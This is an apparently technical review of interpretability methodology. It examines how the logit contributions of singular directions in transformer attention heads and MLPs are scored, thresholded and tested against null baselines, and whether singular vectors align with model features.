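Suppose head A has five directions that score 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 on a prompt, and head B has five that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

| Summary | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Count above 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Count above 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest direction's share | 100% | 25% |

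Heads A and B contribute equally to the logit difference, but A looks four times as important when judged by the maximum score, and B looks four times as important when judged by the count above 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces B's count to zero.

Head A's largest direction has a share of 100% because the scores of the other four directions, all non-zero, add up to zero. Shares become meaningless when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, a head with scores of 3.0 and −2.9 has a total of 0.1, so its larger direction would have a share of 3,000%.

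Unlike the sum, the mean over directions depends on how many directions one counts. Including the 703 directions of an augmented OV matrix that are only rounding error would make the mean about 12 times smaller without changing what the head does.

The sum hides opposing contributions, because positive and negative scores cancel. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the margin between two answers exactly among a model's components. Flipping the class in the prompt changed the margin by −1.33. One band of layers contributed −1.12 and a group of components that the paper calls readers contributed −0.36, while the late MLPs contributed +0.25. Adding up positive and negative scores separately keeps this information with little extra computation. Head A would then have totals of 2.3 and −0.3, and head B would have 2.0 and 0.

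### The sum survives a rotation, but the maximum and the count do not

Let $o$ be a head's output at the last token and $w$ the centred readout direction divided by the final scale, so that the head's direct contribution is $o \cdot w$. The write vectors $v_k$ have length one and are at right angles, so the amount that direction $k$ writes, $\sigma_k(\nu \cdot u_k)$, is simply $o \cdot v_k$. Its score is therefore

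$$c_k = (o \cdot v_k)(v_k \cdot w)$$

The singular value and the read vector no longer appear, so once we know the head's output, the scores depend only on the axes along which we split it.

Now take any other set of perpendicular unit vectors $v'_1, \dots, v'_n$ that spans the same space, such as a rotated copy of the write vectors. Because $o$ lies in that space, it equals the sum of its components along the new axes, and so

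$$\sum_k c'_k = \Big(\sum_k (o \cdot v'_k)\,v'_k\Big)\cdot w = o \cdot w$$

The sum of the scores is the same for every choice of axes, but the maximum and the count above a threshold can change. For example, take $o = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the vectors used in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The scores along the ordinary axes are 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 22.5 degrees changes them to 1.207 and −0.207. The sum is still 1, but the maximum has risen by about a fifth, and the number of directions scoring above 1.1 has gone from zero to one.

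A rotation can also make all the scores equal. If one direction scores above the average and another scores below it, turning the pair by 90 degrees within their plane swaps their scores, so at some angle in between one of them scores exactly the average. Fixing that direction and repeating the step with the others eventually brings every score to the average. For both head A and head B, this gives five directions that each score 0.4, so on these axes the two heads have the same maximum and the same count at every threshold.

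So whether a head "has one strong direction" depends on the chosen axes as well as the head. The same applies to attention scores. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits these scores into one term per singular direction and takes a few large terms as a sign that those directions represent features. Comparing the result with other axes would strengthen that inference, because some axes concentrate almost any score into a few terms.

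### The largest score one direction can have

How far could a rotation push the maximum? Let $\theta$ be the angle between $o$ and $w$, and consider a unit direction $d$ in their plane, at an angle $\varphi$ from $o$ towards $w$. Its score is

$$(o \cdot d)(d \cdot w) = |o||w|\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta - \varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}|o||w|\big[\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\big]$$

The second cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when $\varphi = \theta/2$, which puts $d$ halfway between the two vectors. Tilting $d$ out of the plane can only shrink both dot products. The largest possible score is therefore

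$$\frac{o \cdot w + |o||w|}{2}$$

This exceeds the head's total unless $o$ and $w$ point the same way. If they are at right angles, the head contributes nothing, yet the direction halfway between them scores $|o||w|/2$. The direction perpendicular to that one in the same plane scores $-|o||w|/2$. A search for high-scoring directions could therefore find one in a head with no direct effect on the answer.

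For directions inside a head's output space, $w$ in this formula means the part of the readout direction that lies in that space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|o||w|$ is then at least the sum of the absolute scores on any set of axes. Head A's absolute scores add up to 2.6, so some direction in its output space scores at least $(2.0 + 2.6)/2 = 2.3$. By the same reasoning, some direction in head B's output space scores at least 2.0. The original difference between 2.0 and 0.5 was therefore mostly due to the axes on which each head was scored.

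A direction can score above the head's total because it moves the state in a way the head did not, so such a score doesn't show that the direction isolates the relevant computation and leaves out noise. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the axis along $o$ contains everything the head wrote and scores exactly 1. The halfway direction scores 1.207 because it moves the state partly along the second coordinate, where the head wrote nothing. The perpendicular direction moves the state back by the same amount and scores −0.207, so neither the excess nor the negative score reflects anything the head wrote.

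### Inflated effects in trained directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz developed this argument to explain a puzzle in published results. Researchers often copy part of a model's internal state from one prompt (the source) into a run on another, and measure how far the answer moves towards the source's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying only the state's component along it changes the answer. Copying this one component often moves the answer further than copying the entire state. One published sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the entire state scores 100%.

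If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states, the effect of copying along $d$ is approximately $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, where $w$ is now the gradient of the answer's logit difference with respect to the state. This is the formula for a direction's score with $\Delta$ in place of $o$, so the same bound applies. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions whose effect exceeds that of copying the whole state.

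They tested this at the final residual stream, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Across fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss that targeted the whole-state effect, and the resulting effect differed from that target by a median of 3.0%. Since only the loss differed, most of the excess must come from the loss.

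The size of the possible excess depends on the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$. The best direction's effect, as a multiple of the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

On tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a multiple of about 3.3. Before any training, the angle predicted the largest measured effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

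In the earlier layers of six small models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could reach. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the answer even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt, and acted largely through changes in attention.

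On IOI with twenty names, by contrast, even the best single direction at the final state had a smaller average effect than the whole state in every model. Each pair of names has its own readout direction, so no fixed direction can match them all. In an idealised case of two prompts with perpendicular readout directions, the best single direction accounts for only half of the total effect. Maximum scores from IOI and the pronoun task are therefore not comparable.

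Singular vectors are computed from the weights alone and are not optimised for a large effect, so they do not have this bias. Keeping only the highest-scoring one reintroduces some of it. The bias is limited for a head because its directions span only 65 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a formula for a direction confined to a subspace. If the head's other 64 dimensions are random relative to the readout direction, the formula allows a score of about 1.5 times the head's total at an angle of 80 degrees, compared with 3.4 times for an unconfined direction. An MLP's output directions span all 768 dimensions, so this limit does not apply to it.

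They recommend that anyone reporting a learned effect also report the whole-state effect at the same site, and attribute any excess to the training objective. The equivalent for singular directions is to report the head's total next to its maximum, which requires no extra computation because the total is already part of the calculation.

### Choosing a threshold

Ahmad and colleagues base their sparsity figures on a count of mask weights above 0.01, rather than a count of logit effects. They give no reason for the cutoff, but it probably matters little. Their tables list 22 weights across the three tasks, four below 0.0001 and the rest 0.15 or higher, so any cutoff between 0.0001 and 0.1 would classify all 22 the same way. These are hand-picked examples, so the full set may have more weights between 0.0001 and 0.15.

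Logit scores have no such gap. The swap results suggested that the four main gendered directions contribute about 0.12 logits per unit of write. If that holds for each of them, their average contributions to the correct pronoun are roughly these:

| Direction | Average contribution (logits) | Share of the 2.7-logit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Head 10.9, first | 0.51 | 19% |
| Head 10.9, second | 0.36 | 13% |
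| Head 9.7, second | 0.30 | 11% |
| Head 11.8, seventh | 0.21 | 8% |

Four directions score above 0.1, three above 0.25 and one above 0.4. The scores give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another. When scores fall off smoothly like this, a plot of the count against the threshold is less misleading than a single count, and it takes no extra computation.

A fixed threshold in logits has the same meaning in odds for any model, since an extra 0.1 logits always multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.11. But a model with larger logit differences tends to have more directions above the threshold, even if its computation is no more widely spread. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the mean logit difference corrects for this. One percent would be 0.027 logits for pronouns and 0.036 for IOI, using Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 for IOI. The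 fraction should apply to the mean over prompts and not to each prompt separately, because a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided has a total logit difference close to zero, so almost every direction would pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise divide the mean effect by the mean total.

One can also fix the number of directions instead of the threshold. Gema and colleagues rank heads by their logit contribution and disable the top 20 or 50. Methods whose scores have different units can then be compared, because each selects the same number of heads. But this doesn't show how many heads matter, and the comparison may change if a different number is chosen, as it did between the logit score and the attention-only baseline on Gemma-3-27B.

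Choosing any threshold rule after seeing the scores makes it easy to get the count one wants. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold clearly fails and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits this practice with three of its most useful results, all of which began as failures to meet a threshold.

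Setting thresholds in advance doesn't help much if they are very low. Manvi and Tajreen describe their tests of tiled directions as pre-registered. One required only that the tiled directions' average energy lift exceed that of random directions by 0.005, when typical values for the MLP output matrices were above 0.1. Another required a rank correlation of just 0.05 between predicted and actual changes in the logits. That test exempted the first six layers, which they justify by the low correlations they measured there. With thresholds this low, the perfect pass rate is not very surprising.

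### Chance findings among thousands of candidates

The maximum of many noisy scores tends to be large even if no direction contributes to the task. If each direction's average score were pure noise with a standard deviation of one unit, the highest score among 65 independent directions would typically be about 2.3 units, compared with about 3.2 among 768 and 3.8 among 9,360. An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small would therefore tend to have a larger maximum than a head just because it has more directions.

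Counts have the same problem. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the expected number of false positives as the number of tests times the false-positive rate. If none of GPT-2 small's 9,360 OV directions had any real effect, about 468 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Adding the MLP output directions raises this to about 929. Correlation between the tests doesn't change the expected number, but correlated false positives tend to occur in clusters.

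*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known warning about this problem in brain imaging. Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found apparent brain activity because they tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive among 9,360 directions to at most 5% requires each direction that passes to have a p-value of at most about 0.000005, which means an average score more than 4.5 standard errors from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the directions that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05\,i/n$,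 where $i$ is its rank and $n$ is the number of tests. The direction with that p-value passes, as do all those ranked before it.

Suppose 300 of the 9,360 directions have real effects that are easy to detect. An uncorrected test would pass those 300 plus about 453 others, so most of the directions that passed would be false positives. Benjamini–Hochberg would pass the 300 plus roughly 16 others. This is reasonable for a first survey, where a few false positives do little harm. If the claim concerns one particular direction, Bonferroni is safer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* controlled the false discovery rate at 5% for its singular directions and neurons, and kept the number of tests small by choosing candidates from the weights before running any intervention.

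The same selection effect distorts estimates of size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that if researchers scan many components and report the best one, the ordinary confidence interval for its score will be too optimistic. The paper suggests reporting the plain estimate beside a Bonferroni-corrected interval. It also recommends comparing two sets of components on the same prompts, since the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score.

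### Significant directions that hardly matter

These corrections account for chance, but a direction can have a real effect that is too small to matter. For example, the mean activations of head 11.7's first direction on "he" and "she" prompts are about one standard deviation apart. With roughly 150 prompts per group, that gap is nearly nine standard errors, enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction across every direction in the model. But at 0.12 logits per unit, the direction would add only about 0.025 logits to the correct pronoun, or 1% of the lead.

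With more prompts, directions with smaller effects pass a significance test. A direction that adds 0.001 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, passes an uncorrected 5% test at about 40,000 prompts, which templates can generate in seconds. Hardly any direction has an average of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly all would pass, and the count would mostly depend on the size of the dataset. The count should therefore include only directions whose average effect is both statistically significant and above a minimum size.

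A direction can also have a sizeable effect unrelated to the task. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured how much each of 1,600 attention heads affects a choice between letters, then repeated the procedure at points in the text where the model had nothing to decide. Even with Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, 309 heads tested positive and 282 negative at these empty points. The top 16 heads had an average effect of 0.16 there, compared with 0.26 at real decisions. This happens because some heads sharpen or flatten the distribution over letters throughout the text, which consistently moves the margin between any two letters. Subtracting each head's average effect at the empty points fixed the problem, and no heads passed the test when one half of the empty points was then compared with the other.

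Statistical correction could not have detected this, because the effects were real and repeatable. The mistake was comparing them with zero. The class contrast does a similar job for pronouns by removing any effect that is the same on both kinds of prompt.

### Building a null baseline

Different baselines rule out different explanations of a high maximum or a large count. To find out whether the singular vectors concentrate a head's contribution more than arbitrary axes would, one can compare them with random axes in the same space:

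1. Record the head's output $o$ on each prompt, along with the readout direction and the final scale.
2. Apply a random rotation to the head's 65 write vectors, within the space they span.
3. Score the rotated directions with $(o \cdot v'_k)(v'_k \cdot w)$, and average over prompts.
4. Store the maximum and the count, and repeat with several hundred rotations.

The model runs only once per prompt, and the scores have the same sum for every set of axes, which is a useful check on the code. Suppose that on one prompt a head has a total of 2 logits and $|o||w|$ is 10. Scores on random axes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15 logits, and the largest of the 65 would typically be around 0.5. No axis could score above 6. A singular direction that scores 0.4 in this head is therefore ordinary, but a score of 2 is well outside the range that random axes produce.

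Shuffling the labels tests whether a direction's activity is related to the answer. For pronouns, one would randomly reassign the "he" and "she" labels among the stored activations and recompute every direction's class contrast. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value a direction can get is about 0.001, which is far too large to pass a Bonferroni correction across 9,360 directions. Passing would take nearly 190,000 shuffles. *Characterize Then Distill* had a similar problem with bootstrap p-values, which produced 13 discoveries in pure noise, and switched to t-tests.

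A solution that needs less computation is to record only the largest contrast among all directions in each shuffle. The threshold is then the value that 5% of these maxima exceed, which accounts for the number of directions and the overlap between them. Dividing each contrast by its standard error first keeps the noisiest directions from setting the threshold for the rest. If several prompts use the same name, the shuffle has to move them together because they are not independent evidence.

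*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of this idea. For each feature it generates a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same statistical relationships to the other features but no information of its own about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its knockoff by a large enough margin. The paper reports 129 discoveries. The method limits the share of false discoveries to 10% on average over repeated analyses, so the paper slightly overstates the guarantee when it says researchers can claim that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The knockoff test checks whether a feature's activation predicts the label, so a feature could pass and still have no effect on the logits.

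The natural baseline for an intervention on a whole group is the same intervention on a random group of the same size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* disabled its 20 readers, its 24 opposing components (which it calls brakes) and then both groups together, and compared each result with disabling random sets of matching size. For singular directions, a fairer comparison would also match the random sets on the size of their writes, because removing large writes disturbs later layers whatever their direction.

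Selecting the directions with the highest scores tends to overstate their true averages, because some rank high by luck. To address this, one can select the top directions on half of the prompts and report their scores on the held-out half. The scores of the lucky directions will then fall back towards their true averages, whatever the shape of the noise. The two halves should use different names and templates, or the quirks of particular names and templates will affect the scores in both.

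Testing on new prompts does not remove inflation caused by geometry. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, on IOI templates DAS had not seen in training, the effects of its directions still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 cases with two names. The excess persists because the angle between the change in the state and the readout direction is much the same on new prompts. Detecting it requires comparing each direction's effect with the whole-state effect.

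## Whether singular vectors are the right directions to score

A head's largest score and its number of large scores depend on the choice of axes, so choosing singular vectors needs a justification other than the fact that their scores add up. Researchers who use singular vectors usually hope they match the model's features. A feature is a property of the text, such as "the subject is female", that the model represents by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream.

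### What singular vectors offer

Singular vectors take little compute to find and require no training or dataset. Anyone who decomposes the same matrix under the same conventions gets the same vectors, apart from their signs. The singular values also rank the directions by gain, the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along each read vector.

Singular vectors also pair perpendicular inputs with perpendicular outputs. The two-by-two matrix decomposed earlier, with rows $(4, 6)$ and $(-3, 8)$, maps the perpendicular inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 6)$ and $(-3, 8)$, which are not perpendicular, so scores along those inputs would describe overlapping writes. The read vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ produce $(0, 10)$ and $(5, 0)$, which don't overlap. When the singular values all differ, no other full set of perpendicular inputs has perpendicular outputs.

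Several studies have also found singular vectors that seem to have recognisable functions. In head 9.6, a name mover, Ahmad and colleagues identify separate directions for semantic separation, entity salience and the start of a sequence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which heads in different layers communicate through subspaces aligned with singular vectors. But these findings don't explain why training would align a feature with a singular vector.

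### When singular vectors align with features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* offers an explanation for query-key matrices, starting with a toy model whose features are known. The model learns a direction in a 10-dimensional space for each of 20 features, and a token's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a random strength. The model is trained to recover these strengths from the vector, and its attention head is trained to give a high score when the attending token contains one chosen feature and the attended token contains another.

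Without the attention goal, the features form ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. With it, the query-key matrix develops one large singular value, whose two singular vectors align with the two chosen features. The chosen features also become orthogonal to all the others, which reduces errors in recovering the strengths.

In a larger run, the head had to detect 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, with target scores falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores. Alignment also held across different head widths, context lengths and random seeds. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because complete pairs were then rare.

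The paper proves a version of this for a head that has to detect a single pair, $x_1$ in the attending token and $y_1$ in the attended one. Training to the optimum gives a rank-one matrix whose singular vectors point along

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1, \qquad\text{where}\quad \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all features that can occur in the attending token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is defined the same way for the attended token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the alignment is exact. If they concentrate along some direction, the singular vector turns away from that direction, because a head that reads along it picks up too many other features. Suppose $\Sigma_X$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the chosen feature is $(1, 1)$. The singular vector then points along $(0.25, 1)$,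 which is 31 degrees away from the feature.

The paper measures how crowded a model's features are by the norm of $\Sigma_X$'s relative deviation from an even spread. Its guarantee of approximate alignment is informative only when this norm is below about 0.11 on both sides. In GPT-2 small, with 24,576 sparse autoencoder features per layer used in place of the true ones, the norm is between 10 and 55.

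So the theorem doesn't guarantee alignment in GPT-2, although it could still occur. In a simulation that covered the same range of crowding, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees) even near the top of the range. This was an easy test because it crowded the features along a single random direction, and the features that mattered to the head started out at right angles to one another. Multiplying a singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ to undo the tilt improved the match considerably, but this requires an estimate of the features, which the singular vectors were supposed to provide.

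Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the paper tests indirectly whether singular directions align with them, by checking whether a few directions account for most of an attention score. This score is relative, meaning the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. For relevant heads in Pythia-160M, a small open model with published training checkpoints, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the relative score on an IOI prompt, and the number fell during training.

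That count somewhat overstates the concentration, because a few large positive terms can reach the total while the rest cancel out. A second measure, which compares the average size of the terms with their mean square, avoids this problem. By this measure too, the scores became more concentrated during training, and randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the effect. But rotating both sets of vectors produces a different matrix, so this control doesn't compare different axes for the same head. It shows that the singular values alone don't cause the concentration.

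These results all concern query-key matrices, which is the largest gap for scoring logit contributions. The directions of a query-key matrix write nothing to the residual stream, and the proof relies on training the head to attend correctly. An OV matrix determines what the head writes, so its alignment needs a separate argument. The evidence for OV matrices so far is mostly token labels and the pronoun experiments.

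### Near-equal singular values

Suppose two singular directions have the same singular value $\sigma$. Put their read vectors side by side in a matrix $U = [u_1\ u_2]$ and their write vectors in $V = [v_1\ v_2]$. Together the directions contribute $\sigma UV^\top$ to the weight matrix. Any two-by-two rotation $R$ satisfies $RR^\top = I$, so

$$\sigma\, U V^\top = \sigma\, U R R^\top V^\top = \sigma\,(UR)(VR)^\top$$

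The columns of $UR$ and $VR$ are still orthonormal, so they are equally valid singular directions. The decomposition fixes only the planes that the two pairs of vectors span. If a head detected gender along $u_1$ and number along $u_2$ with equal gain, the decomposition could return any mixture of the two.

Singular values are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal ones make the vectors very sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Consider the first two directions of head 9.7, the one for "their" and "they" (singular value 9.23) and the one for "His" and "He" (8.87). Written in its own singular vectors, this part of the matrix is diagonal. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to both off-diagonal entries turns the vectors by an angle $\theta$, where

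$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{9.23 - 8.87}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.18$, about 2% of either singular value, the angle is 22.5 degrees. Between "he" and "she" prompts, the first direction's write rises by 1.48 units and the second's falls by 5.04. If the vectors turned by this angle, the first direction's change would be about 3.3 or −0.6, depending on which way they turned. An edit this small to the head could therefore more than double the first direction's apparent role in the task or reverse its sign.

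A reader of Millidge and Black's post raised this objection, pointing to a plot in which nearly all of a head's singular values seemed about the same. Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because the head has only 64 meaningful singular values, and the sudden drop to zero after them had compressed the rest of the graph. Replotted without the zeros, the values decayed roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

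With this spacing, rounding error is far too small to mix the directions, but larger changes might. If the singular values fall exponentially from about 10 to 0.6 over 64 directions, each is around 4% smaller than the one before, much like the gap in head 9.7. Further training, or folding in the normalisation gain, could easily change a matrix by a few percent. The problem is probably worse for MLP matrices. Millidge described their singular values as following a power law, in which the relative gap at rank $k$ is proportional to $1/k$, so by rank 500 neighbouring values typically differ by a fraction of a percent.

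A simple remedy is to add up the scores of directions with close singular values and report the total for the group, since their combined score barely changes when the directions mix. One can also perturb the matrix by 1% or 2%, decompose it again and check which high-scoring directions are still there.

### More features than directions

A matrix has no more singular directions than its rank, and those directions are perpendicular to one another. Language models may store more features than that, in directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as features having overlapping directions while a single decoder can still recover each feature's strength to a given accuracy. If a model has more features than dimensions, some must overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions.

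When features overlap, singular vectors can mix them even if there are enough directions for each feature to have its own. Suppose a matrix detects two features along perpendicular inputs $e_1$ and $e_2$, with equal gain, and writes them along unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are 60 degrees apart. The singular read vectors are then $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, and the write vectors point along $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$, so both singular directions mix the two features equally.

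If the readout direction is $w_1$ and only the first feature is present, the matrix contributes 1 to the logit difference (ignoring the final scale). The two singular directions score 0.75 and 0.25. Someone counting the directions that matter would find two, although the model has only one relevant feature.

Activation coefficients are also limited in what they can detect, because each one is a dot product and therefore a linear decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in one dimension. If the features are rarely active, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both almost perfectly, but no linear decoder can explain more than half of the variance of both.

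We don't know how often this happens in attention heads. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is a common sign of superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles can also produce such neurons if the model has rotated them away from the neuron axes. A method that finds the right rotation could then recover those features without any extra directions.

The toy model in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* also suggests that most of a head's singular vectors may still match single features when the head has more features to handle than dimensions. With five dimensions and up to ten pairs to detect, the most important pairs had their own singular directions, and the rest shared the direction with the smallest singular value, where the head could no longer distinguish them. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such dimensions, so it could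 have many directions that each match one feature and a few that mix several. This pattern comes from preliminary experiments on query-key matrices, and it is another reason to be careful with the directions that have the smallest singular values.

The objection may be stronger for MLPs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured how many dimensions of an activation are needed to recover over 99% of the loss increase from zeroing it. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions and MLP outputs needed 95.3%. This is consistent with attention layers writing fewer features than MLPs, but doesn't prove it, because a layer could pack many features into few dimensions.

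One way around the rank limit is to learn the parts by training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. Like singular value decomposition, the method splits a weight matrix into rank-one parts, but there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and they can overlap. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), also allowed this, to find computations in superposition. Training ablates parts and checks the model's output, so the decomposition takes into account what later layers do with what each part writes.

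Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. If that is also true of larger models, decomposing each head's OV matrix separately would split one computation into per-head fragments, each of which might get an unremarkable score. Adding up directions within a head would not recombine these fragments.

### Does a large singular value mean importance?

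Ranking directions by singular value orders them by gain, which is only one factor in a direction's score. Two studies have removed directions to test whether those with smaller singular values can be ignored.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares trained weight matrices with random ones. The singular values of a large random matrix fall within a predictable range, so values outside it are a sign of learning. For a matrix with the shape of GPT-2 small's MLP output matrix, 3,072 by 768, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a typical value. For a square matrix, the range extends down to zero, so many singular values are small even before training. In a non-square matrix, an unusually small singular value can be a result of training.

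To test which directions matter, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in every layer of Pythia-410M, for one type of matrix at a time. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity a lot for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, perplexity rose less as the removed singular values got smaller. For both MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall, and their singular values stayed close to the random range.

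That last result is only weak evidence against scoring OV directions. Singular values don't change when the singular vectors rotate, so a matrix with random-looking singular values can still write along meaningful directions. Staats and colleagues also analysed the value and output matrices separately, and the singular vectors of their product generally differ from those of either matrix.

They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them beforehand made almost no difference. They conclude that these directions become important mainly during fine-tuning. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model that loses directions before fine-tuning can adjust to their absence during training.

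The other study, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 documents, it took the final state's component along the 5% of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with an average from other documents. It compared the result with that of random changes of the same length.

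The changes along the directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, as their low gain implies. But they changed the most likely token in 25 to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

A direction with a small singular value can still matter, because most logits barely affect the prediction. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction by about $\varepsilon^2/2$, measured by KL divergence. Doing the same to two very unlikely tokens changes the logits by the same amount but barely changes the prediction. A direction's singular value is small if tokens across the whole vocabulary hardly differ along it, which can happen even if the few plausible tokens differ a lot.

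The paper found that, in web text after 8 or 32 tokens, 18 to 28% of the squared length of the difference between the top two tokens' unembedding vectors lay in the bottom 5% of directions. That difference is a readout direction for the two tokens. The direct contribution accounts for it automatically, but a shortcut such as ranking write vectors by how far they move all the logits would not.

Removing the bottom directions affected documents unevenly. On the typical document, it raised the loss by about as much as random changes did, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess over random changes accounted for most of the average excess. In nine of the ten models, removing the top 5% of directions raised the loss by at least as much as removing the bottom 5%, so the largest directions also mattered. The bottom directions were small only relative to the others, since their gain was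 still more than half of the typical gain.

Ranking the unembedding's directions by singular value is a poor way to choose which ones to truncate. Dropping the fifth with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than dropping a random subspace of the same size. Dropping the fifth with the least expected effect on the prediction raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than dropping a random subspace did.

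Neither study removed singular directions from OV matrices, which matter most for scoring heads. In those matrices, the mask gives full weight to the 31st direction of head 6.3, which also suggests that directions with small singular values can matter. In Pythia, the largest contributions to attention scores often came from the directions with the smallest singular values. Scoring every direction takes little compute, so there is hardly any reason to discard the small ones in advance.

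### Neurons, autoencoder features and learned subspaces

For an MLP, the obvious alternative is to score neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so the direct contributions of neurons add up just as those of singular directions do. Unlike singular directions, neurons also have a claim to being natural units, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Rotating them would therefore change what the MLP computes.

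Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the verb that agrees with a subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units by estimated effect, replaced each unit outside the top-ranked set with its average, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They then repeated the test, replacing the top-ranked units instead. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, roughly matching the autoencoder features.

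They also tried the coordinates of the MLP's output, and needed about 100 times as many of them as neurons. Singular write vectors are another set of axes for the same output, but they could do much better than the ordinary coordinates, which have no special status in the residual stream.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared units by how well they locate the variables that a model uses in a task. Sparse autoencoder features and principal components generally did no better than the coordinates of the hidden state. Distributed alignment search did best, which shows that better directions than the coordinates exist, though it has the advantage of being trained to locate these variables.

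Single directions of any kind may also be too small a unit to score. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, observe that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". A model can let such features overlap with little interference, while keeping them at right angles to features that often occur alongside them. In their toy model, two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features ended up in two perpendicular subspaces, and the features within each subspace overlapped.

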